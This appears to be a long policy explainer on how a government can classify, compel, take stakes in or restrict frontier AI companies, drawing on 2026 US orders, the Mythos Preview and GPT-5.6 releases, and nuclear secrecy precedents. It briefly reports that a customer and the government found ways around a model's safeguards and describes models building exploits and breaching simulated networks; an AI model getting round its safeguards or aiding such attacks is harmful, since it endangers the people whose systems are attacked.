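# How a government can classify, take over or block the sale of a private AI company once its capabilities are known

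## What the state may want from an AI company, and the means it has

A government that finds an important technology in private hands can declare the knowledge secret, restrict who may buy or use the product, order the company to supply it, take the company over, buy part of it, or forbid its sale to a foreign buyer. American governments have tried such measures on steel mills, chipmakers and makers of encryption software. In 2026 the same choice arose over frontier AI companies, the private firms that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this work once took teams of experienced operators, and that anyone who rents a capable model can now run it without pause at machine speed.

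### What the company holds

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies this file has the model. Customers normally don't receive the file. They send requests over the internet to a copy the company runs, so the company, or a government with power over it, can cut them off at any time.

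The methods used to produce the weights are a separate asset, and in some ways a more valuable one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals the weights can use that model immediately without doing any research, but it will become outdated. Stolen methods provide no model to run at first, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers. Methods are also hard to guard, because some of the best ideas in the field are short enough to give away in an overheard phone call, according to experts at the workshop behind the study. An official can lock a file but has no equivalent way to secure an idea that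 a few dozen people know.

The state may also want a company's findings about the outside world. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use at the time. But such findings are mathematical results, so a state that restricted access to the model would still have to deal with the results themselves.

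A ministry would recognise computing capacity more easily than any other part of the business. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years' technical experience at such a company, lists land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and processors, much as one would list the assets of a steel mill. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier models.

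An AI company's staff are harder to replace and retain than a steel mill's. According to jhallard, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading company and a middling one, much of what they know is not written down, and Californian employers cannot use non-compete clauses to keep them. Meta hired stars from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote, had still not caught up. This is one insider's impression and nobody has measured it, but it points to a real limit on requisition, since a government that takes a data centre cannot make the researchers work with enthusiasm.

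### Secrecy, use and ownership

Arguments about "nationalising AI" often run together three aims that call for different laws.

A state may want to keep an AI company's knowledge from others, which it can do without using the company's model itself. Its main domestic tool is classification, a formal decision that information is secret and that only people with official clearance may have it. Export limits can keep the knowledge from foreigners without restricting domestic trade. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines that order.

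A state may want to use a company's model in its own armed forces, intelligence agencies and network defences. If the company refuses, or offers terms that officials dislike, the state can try to compel it. The American statute most often mentioned is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to put defence orders ahead of its other business. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute over terms of use. A state with this aim needs the company to stay healthy, because it will want next year's model as well as this year's.

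The remaining aim concerns ownership of the firm, which determines who collects the profits and appoints the directors. To influence ownership, the state can seize the company, acquire shares or block a sale. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts President Truman, who seized the country's steel mills against their owners' wishes, with the Trump administration, which took its stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel with the companies' consent. That consent was at least formal, though in the case of U.S. Steel the administration had made the stake a condition of allowing a foreign takeover.

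These aims conflict. Secrecy limits who may work on a system, but a state that wants to use the system needs many good people working on it. Denying a technology to other countries can also lead them to build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis even after it stopped doing so. Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, each built or revived their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

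### Why control and ownership come apart

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company, or of control over it, to the state. The main difficulty with this definition is that a government can own a company without controlling it, or control it without owning it.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides control into four parts: who has custody of the system, who may release a model, who gets access to it, and who has the final say in a dispute. A government can control all four without owning the company. The June 2026 export order, for example, changed who could use two models without changing Anthropic's ownership. China exerts more control, also without taking ownership, by registering models, allocating computing power, directing public purchasing and giving firms administrative guidance. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing therefore has little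 need to seize a company, and good reason not to, since the company might then lose the engineers who made it valuable.

A state could act through computing hardware alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government project to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most kinds of mental work. If the government used its powers under the Defense Production Act to claim the computing resources the project needed, private companies would have none left to train their models. Investors would still own the companies, but the practical result might be close to nationalisation.

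A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* discusses a public "non-controlling claim" on AI companies, in which the public would hold some of the equity but have no say in how the companies are run. It identifies a conflict of interest as the danger. A government that profits from a company may investigate it less eagerly, and the government is also the company's customer and regulator.

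In soft nationalisation, the state gradually gains control of a company through contracts, rules and pressure, without a change of owner. The essay *Soft Nationalization* forecast this path for the United States. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from R Street, a think tank that opposes all such control, instead applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing schemes. By that usage, the "partnership" with AI companies that Donald Trump floated in June 2026 would count as soft nationalisation (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). It seems better to keep the term for control without ownership, since a government shareholding can simply be called that.

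In the discussion beneath *Soft Nationalization*, one of the essay's writers doubted that the government would take ownership of an AI company. If Washington can govern the uses that affect national security, the writer argued, it is unclear what ownership would add to justify the legal and political trouble. A reader objected that this treats AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that officials who became frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would find a way round the obstacles, and that the outcome would be full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. They disagreed mostly about how alarmed governments will become. The American measures of 2026 look more like a gradual version of nationalisation, though none of them came from alarm on the scale the reader had in mind.

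A government that takes control of an AI company may also find that the company is no longer worth controlling. In a thought experiment by jhallard, a government forces a company to hand over a model on official terms, but within a quarter that model is no longer the best available. The government presses harder, senior researchers leave, investors lower their valuation of the company, and the state ends up in command of a firm that has fallen behind. jhallard admits a large exception. As companies automate their own research, they depend less on people who can leave and more on a few executives, whom governments have long experience in dealing with. A state that waits for this to happen might therefore gain control without doing the same damage.

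### What a demonstration changes

Officials have reason to discount what AI companies claim about themselves. The companies need enormous sums from investors, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models use the old sales technique of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. It is harder for officials to discount a claim when the capability has been demonstrated.

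How easily a government can check a company's claim depends on what the company shows. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is very easy to check, because anyone given the code can watch it recover keys and sign messages of their choosing. A subtler result, such as the faster attack on shortened AES, needs experts to go over the reasoning. Break-ins fall somewhere between. In a British and American government test of July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, the strongest closed models got all the way through a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The same job would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers had switched the safeguards off, so ordinary customers would have met a model more likely to refuse. A thief with the weights might not, and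 this is the case that worries a security agency.

Rivals also learn from a demonstration that the goal is within reach, which helps them decide where to spend their money even if they learn nothing about the method. Sometimes they can infer part of the method too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Outsiders could see the idea in the product and reverse-engineer it. Keeping the details secret may still delay rivals after that, but when officials have to decide, they will rarely know whether the delay will last weeks or years.

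The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control. One is a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, especially if its own maker admits that general release would be unsafe. OpenAI made such an admission in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Cairo Review holds that a company which withholds a model on such grounds has already conceded the central premise of state control. That goes a little too far, because one can agree that somebody must restrict a model without agreeing that it should be the government. But the company does lose its simplest defence, that its model is a product like any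 other.

The state's options depend as much on whom a company tells about a capability as on what it tells them. If the company reports privately to officials, few people know the capability exists, and the state can still try to keep its existence secret by asking the company to say nothing or by classifying the information where the law allows. After a public demonstration, rivals already know about the capability, but the state can still restrict access to the model and protect what the company held back, which may be the weights, the method or the working code. If the company published the code as well, there is little left to classify. When a company reports only in private, however, outside experts cannot check the claim and the people at risk do not know that they should defend themselves.

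### An invented case

Suppose a company in a mid-sized democracy invites bank security chiefs and a few journalists to watch its new model break into well-defended systems. The model succeeds in an afternoon, and by evening three ministries want something from the company.

The interior ministry, which runs the code-breaking agency, wants secrecy. It would classify the method, move the weights to a guarded building and cut off foreign customers. The defence ministry wants to use the model on its own networks within a month, free of the company's usage rules, and to have the people who built it keep improving it. A foreign fund owns thirty per cent of the firm and has just bid for the rest. The economy ministry is concerned about ownership and would block the bid or buy a stake.

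Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they conflict. A third of the engineers hold foreign passports, so the interior ministry's clearance rules would exclude people the defence ministry is counting on. The blocked bid would also have paid for the next data centre. The interior ministry is a day too late to try to hide the model's existence, because the company invited journalists without telephoning the ministry first, so it can now protect only the details.

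### The order of the measures

A government has to know what a model can do before it can respond, so how it finds out comes first. The next topic is secrecy, which includes the classification of knowledge that a private company produced; the case of cryptography, where officials asked researchers to stop; and export licence orders against a model already on the market. Compulsion, which can give a government use of a model, comes after that. The measures that affect ownership follow, starting with outright seizure and its cost, then government shares and blocked sales. Press leaks come last because they can undo the secrecy that several of the other measures rely on.

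## How the government learns what a model can do

Officials can hear about a new capability from the company that built the model, from their own testers, from a customer or rival, or from the news once the model is on sale. The case that changed American policy began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

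Anthropic reported that within a few weeks it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and they turned up in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to achieve something, such as control of the machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding it back. Mythos Preview could make the building blocks of an exploit and join them into a complete attack.

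Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Outsiders could not verify much of the announcement because Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws. It explained in its technical post that more than 99 per cent of them had not yet been patched, so describing them would have helped attackers.

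The British government could check some of what Claude Mythos Preview can do through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute gave the model puzzles that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and simulated attacks on whole networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the institute, records continued improvement on the puzzles and a significant improvement on the simulated attacks. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

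The research group Epoch AI published the fullest review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, in June 2026. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this to some testers having used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to several of the older tests being too easy to separate the two.

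Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money. For the maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of human time.

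So the alarm was well founded, at least about exploits. But the review appeared on 11 June, nine days after the president signed an order on the subject. Officials had to decide in the spring, using the company's account, the British tests and whatever their own agencies had seen.

### How the news reached officials

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first to take the claims seriously. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), he worked with the White House chief of staff to reopen relations with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been trying to cut off since February, and then helped finish the cybersecurity order.

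The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had more direct information because it was using the model. Two unnamed sources told Axios in April (*Scoop*, 2026) that the agency had Mythos Preview, although its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. An agency that can run a model itself relies less on the company's description of it but still depends on the company to supply it. When the June export order made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

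Civilian testing, which was older, was done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not require anyone to make the test results public.

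A customer gave one of the June warnings. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites news reports that a company using Anthropic's models had found a way around some of the safeguards, as had the federal government. Such warnings are valuable because customers try things that developers did not think of, but they come late, after the models are on the market. Paul, Weiss caution that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models, which people can download and keep.

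A private briefing gives officials the most time to respond but leaves everyone else uninformed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. These conversations began in the summer but became public only in December. The Mythos announcement, by contrast, had alerted the government and its adversaries on the same day.

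### The abandoned signing

At the end of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. This was a large change for an administration that had come into office promising to free AI from government. A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become "a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models.

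An executive order was ready to sign by the third week of May, but the White House withdrew it on 21 May. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), a vendor's briefing that relays CBS News, mentions lobbying calls from technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is thin evidence of why the White House withdrew the order. The dispute over how long the review should last is better documented. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could pass it to other partners, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts.

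Accounts differ on whether the draft order would have made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing. BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order, the number of days and a consulting role for the commerce secretary. A change from mandatory to voluntary testing would surely have been notable, which suggests the draft was voluntary too. BGR's version is probably the safer one. If it is right, the review was voluntary from the start, and the companies won a shorter one in May.

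### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Donald Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a test and a procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cyber-defence agency, CISA.

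The test is a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials set a threshold, and a model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what would bring its model into the scheme. Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, the order has no procedure for a model that is dangerous in another field, such as biology.

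The procedure is voluntary and has three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure with it.

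The 30 days end when the company releases the model to those trusted partners. Many summaries describe them as the 30 days before public release, which would give the government less time with the model before the public gets it. If a company releases the model to partners a month before everyone else, the government may have had it for two months by the time of the public release.

Officials can pass what they learn about software flaws to a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, which the order also created. The clearinghouse checks the flaws, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates the distribution of patches, again with companies that choose to take part.

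The order includes no step for approving or refusing a model's release, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This protection is narrow. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the export powers that the Commerce Department used ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who felt forced into the scheme could not sue under 3(c).

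The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme might miss a danger because a major developer stays out, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that an agency that collects sensitive details of many advanced models could become a target for spies. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order this administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

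### What the national security memorandum adds

Three days later Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and its main purpose is to get them the best commercial models faster. It contains nothing about licensing or about reviewing models before release.

The memorandum does strengthen the government's ability to learn what AI models can do. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Officials were also to plan an "AI test range" and secure computing centres, without which an agency can do little with a large model. The NSA and other agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which could include joint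 exercises in attacking models and help with vetting staff. An official who runs such exercises inside a company will learn a good deal about its unreleased work. The memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign models, whose developers will not bring them to the NSA for testing.

The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The published text adds testing capacity but no power over releases, though the public would not be able to see any provisions on private models in the annex.

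### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first developer to go through something like the new procedure, weeks before the procedure existed. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company had already shown officials the model's capabilities and its release plans, and it said it was limiting the launch at their request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the announcement and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the change "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

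The delay was only twelve days, but the order doesn't mention the sequence of showing the model, receiving a request, limiting the release and waiting for clearance. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried officials. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, objected publicly that such restrictions abandoned the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

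### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework itself. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified.

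The next day officials went through the document with a group of companies that included Meta and Nvidia. The public knows about it from people briefed on those meetings, who told Axios for an August *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and only limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reads the limit on access as applying to the developer's own staff. That would matter a great deal, because companies use unreleased models in their own research, and a month without one would set that research back.

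Companies also heard that they should submit models close to launch rather than early versions. This makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to act on the results. A developer that learns of a problem a few weeks before launch has already spent the money to develop the model and probably told its investors about the launch.

The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Covering them would be impractical, because a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer and nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread across the internet. But this means officials get advance notice of the models they already have the most influence over.

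Secrecy also weakens a voluntary scheme. Companies outside the meetings may not opt in because they don't know enough about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody had told allied governments whether they could count as trusted partners. The document was unpublished when CBS News (2026) asked about it on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

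### Voluntary review or a licence in practice

The administration's position is that the framework is voluntary, the order disclaims any licensing power, and no law obliges a developer to submit a model. This position has some support. Nobody has shown that the government penalized a company for declining a review, and OpenAI described what it did in June as agreeing to a request.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this description is no longer accurate. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had made the case for the Center in August, conceding that no single step amounts to a licence but arguing that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public may have it. The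 threat created by the June export order made later requests hard to refuse. Conner worries most about favouritism. He writes that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president had invested go ahead.

Critics on the right have reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime and cited the treatment of GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of R Street, whom Nolan quotes, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) adds a legal argument, that the order rests on broad executive discretion and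 avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must publish a proposed rule and answer comments on it. In a Lawfare discussion, the former White House adviser Dean Ball considered why the executive branch has no clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory.

In December VandeHei made the strongest claim so far. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He names no models, dates or sources for this last claim, which would nearly settle the argument if it means that the government refused to let companies release models they had built. He may mean only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which the government was already known to have "pulled back" in some sense. "Rejected" suggests something more, but no other outlet has confirmed it. VandeHei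 considers the arrangement smart and proactive, but admits it is unclear why the government keeps it hidden.

On the public record, the largest American developers are in effect licensed, but the procedure differs from ordinary licensing. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expects a decision by some date and can appeal against a refusal. The developers of 2026 had at most a 30-day limit on access, and GPT-5.6 went through before that limit was in place. Unlike a licence applicant, a company was also free in principle to release a model without asking, leaving the government to find a legal power to stop it. None of the three leading companies is known to have tried this since June.

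Some critics still want the government involved. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and asks Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. Moving the work there would be difficult because the expertise is at the NSA. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. The agency is also used to keeping what it learns secret.

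## Classifying knowledge that a private company produced

The NSA can classify its own report on a company's model, but it has no general power to classify what the company itself knows, because American secrecy rules mostly cover the government's own information. Two statutes also cover some private information. One applies to nuclear knowledge, whoever has it, and the other applies to inventions that someone has tried to patent.

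### The ownership test

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, sets the rules for information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the system. Its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), which its director signed in August, treats the order as the source of the rules. ISOO was still issuing notices about classified material in late September.

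Under the order, an official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. It must fall into one of eight listed categories. The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

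An AI company's research could often meet every condition except ownership. The categories include cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage. But a training method that a company developed with its own money and staff belongs to the company. The order also makes ownership part of its definition of "information", so the definition doesn't cover such a method.

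The order defines many terms but not "control", which leaves some room for argument. An official might say that a model running on the NSA's own computers is under the government's control. That could well be true of the agency's copy and its test results, but it would be a stretch to say the same of the original weights in the company's data centre or of what the company's engineers remember.

A separate clause, which scientists sometimes look to for protection, forbids officials to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". It would not protect a mathematician who found a new attack on a cipher, because the attack is clearly related to national security even though it is pure mathematics. The ownership condition would protect the mathematician. The order also forbids classification that aims to restrain competition, and tells officials not to classify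 information when there is significant doubt about the need. But a company could not sue under any of these rules, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Contracts and clearances

The position changes when a company works for the government, because information "produced by or for" an agency can be classified even if a private engineer wrote all of it. A company that trains a model under a classified contract should therefore expect the results to be secret. Under the order, a contractor's employee who comes up with something they believe needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. Selling the Pentagon an ordinary subscription presumably does not expose the company's other research to classification, though much would depend on the contract's wording.

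A company's own documents can also be classified if they draw on secrets the government has shared with it. The order counts a new document as classified if it restates, paraphrases or incorporates information that is already secret. Under the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, officials may share their classified assessments with developers. If a researcher summarised such an assessment in a memo, the memo would be classified, and colleagues without a security clearance could not read it. The company could still discuss a flaw if it could show that its own staff had found it before the briefing.

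A clearance gives officials a reason to suspect that a researcher's later ideas came from secret material, and the researcher may find this hard to disprove. It does not make those ideas government property. The clearances that the NSA proposed in 2026 therefore matter legally as well as practically. The best illustration is the laser fusion company KMS, whose troubles arose under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear knowledge.

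### Restricted Data

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The 1954 Act created the present definition of Restricted Data, which is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified. Executive Order 13526 leaves the classification of Restricted Data to the Act.

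As Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it is. This is why people call it "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies even if the government does not own the information. A private person may lawfully produce Restricted Data but may not pass it to anyone without authorisation, and an inventor without a clearance might even lose the right to keep the work.

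For decades officials mostly enforced this by asking people to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they stopped. Under a 1972 public notice, "any person" who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes was to contact the Commission for guidance on classification, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy.

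Public interest groups objected to the idea that a private citizen's thoughts could be born secret. In 1998 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers, responded with a regulation under which only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information (Secrecy News, 2001). They must make the decision personally and in writing. The regulation fits awkwardly with a statute under which the information is already secret, but a junior official can no longer make the decision alone.

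**SILEX.** The secretary first used the regulation in June 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and in 1996 the American firm USEC had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is less than a page long. It states that "certain elements" of the process are Restricted Data but does not name them, since that would reveal them. A department official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. They had little reason to object, because classification also keeps a process from competitors.

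The Federation's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls SILEX "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. The Federation had once described it as the only case of its kind, but corrected this after Department of Energy officials, one of them retired, recalled two others. One involved a similar laser method, and the other was KMS Fusion.

**KMS Fusion.** Keith Brueckner was a physicist who had advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In the late 1960s his computer simulations suggested that a laser could squeeze a pellet of fuel until its atoms fused, a process that might one day power a reactor. He took the idea to Kip Siegel, an entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries. When Brueckner told the government in October 1969, officials ordered both men to stop because the scheme was too similar to the secret design of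 the bomb and because they thought Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a contractor. A government laboratory at Livermore had been working on laser fusion in secret since 1960.

Accounts differ on how harshly officials behaved. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which relies on the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that they threatened Brueckner with jail. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Keith Brueckner by Alex Wellerstein* (2008), Brueckner remembered milder treatment. He said that he and Siegel appealed to the Commission, that its chairman let them go ahead, and that the delay lasted a few months. Wellerstein noted that the dealings seem less friendly in letters from the time, which are probably more reliable than Brueckner's memory forty years later.

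The Atomic Energy Commission and the company, KMS, compromised on a "no-fund contract", apparently one under which the Commission paid nothing but could hold KMS to its secrecy rules. In an internal memorandum, *Laser Classification Panel* (1971), the Commission's director of classification wrote that KMS seemed content with the contract. He also warned that prolonged strict secrecy over civilian laser work could become a serious administrative and political problem.

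In the end, the lifting of secrecy hurt KMS more than the secrecy itself. In May 1972 the government allowed John Nuckolls of Livermore to speak publicly about laser fusion, and in September he published the basic method in *Nature*, where competitors could read what KMS had hoped to own. In May 1974 KMS still became the first in the United States to produce neutrons by laser fusion, as GAO, the congressional audit office, recorded in 1978, but it never got near a working reactor. An AI company that accepted secrecy in exchange for permission to continue its work would run the same commercial risk, because the government alone would decide when competitors could read about that work.

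### When a model produces nuclear secrets

A language model could assemble public facts about nuclear physics into something that the government considers secret. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton analysis by Zhang and Henderson, argues that the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to such output. If a model's answer explained how to build a nuclear bomb, the model's developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact in the answer was already public. The secretary of energy could issue a subpoena to examine the model's output, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the Act.

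The analysis treats closed and open models differently. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Users of an open model can remove such filters. If people can extract the nuclear information from the weights, those weights, or whatever part of them holds it, may have been born secret during training. The developer would then have created, possibly without knowing it, a file that it could not lawfully publish.

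What the developer knew does matter, because the Act punishes communicating the data only when the developer intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this requirement may protect developers less than they hope. Leading companies have publicly warned that their models might help people build nuclear weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence against them. If they are right, a company that studied the danger and published its concerns would be in a worse legal position than one that never studied it.

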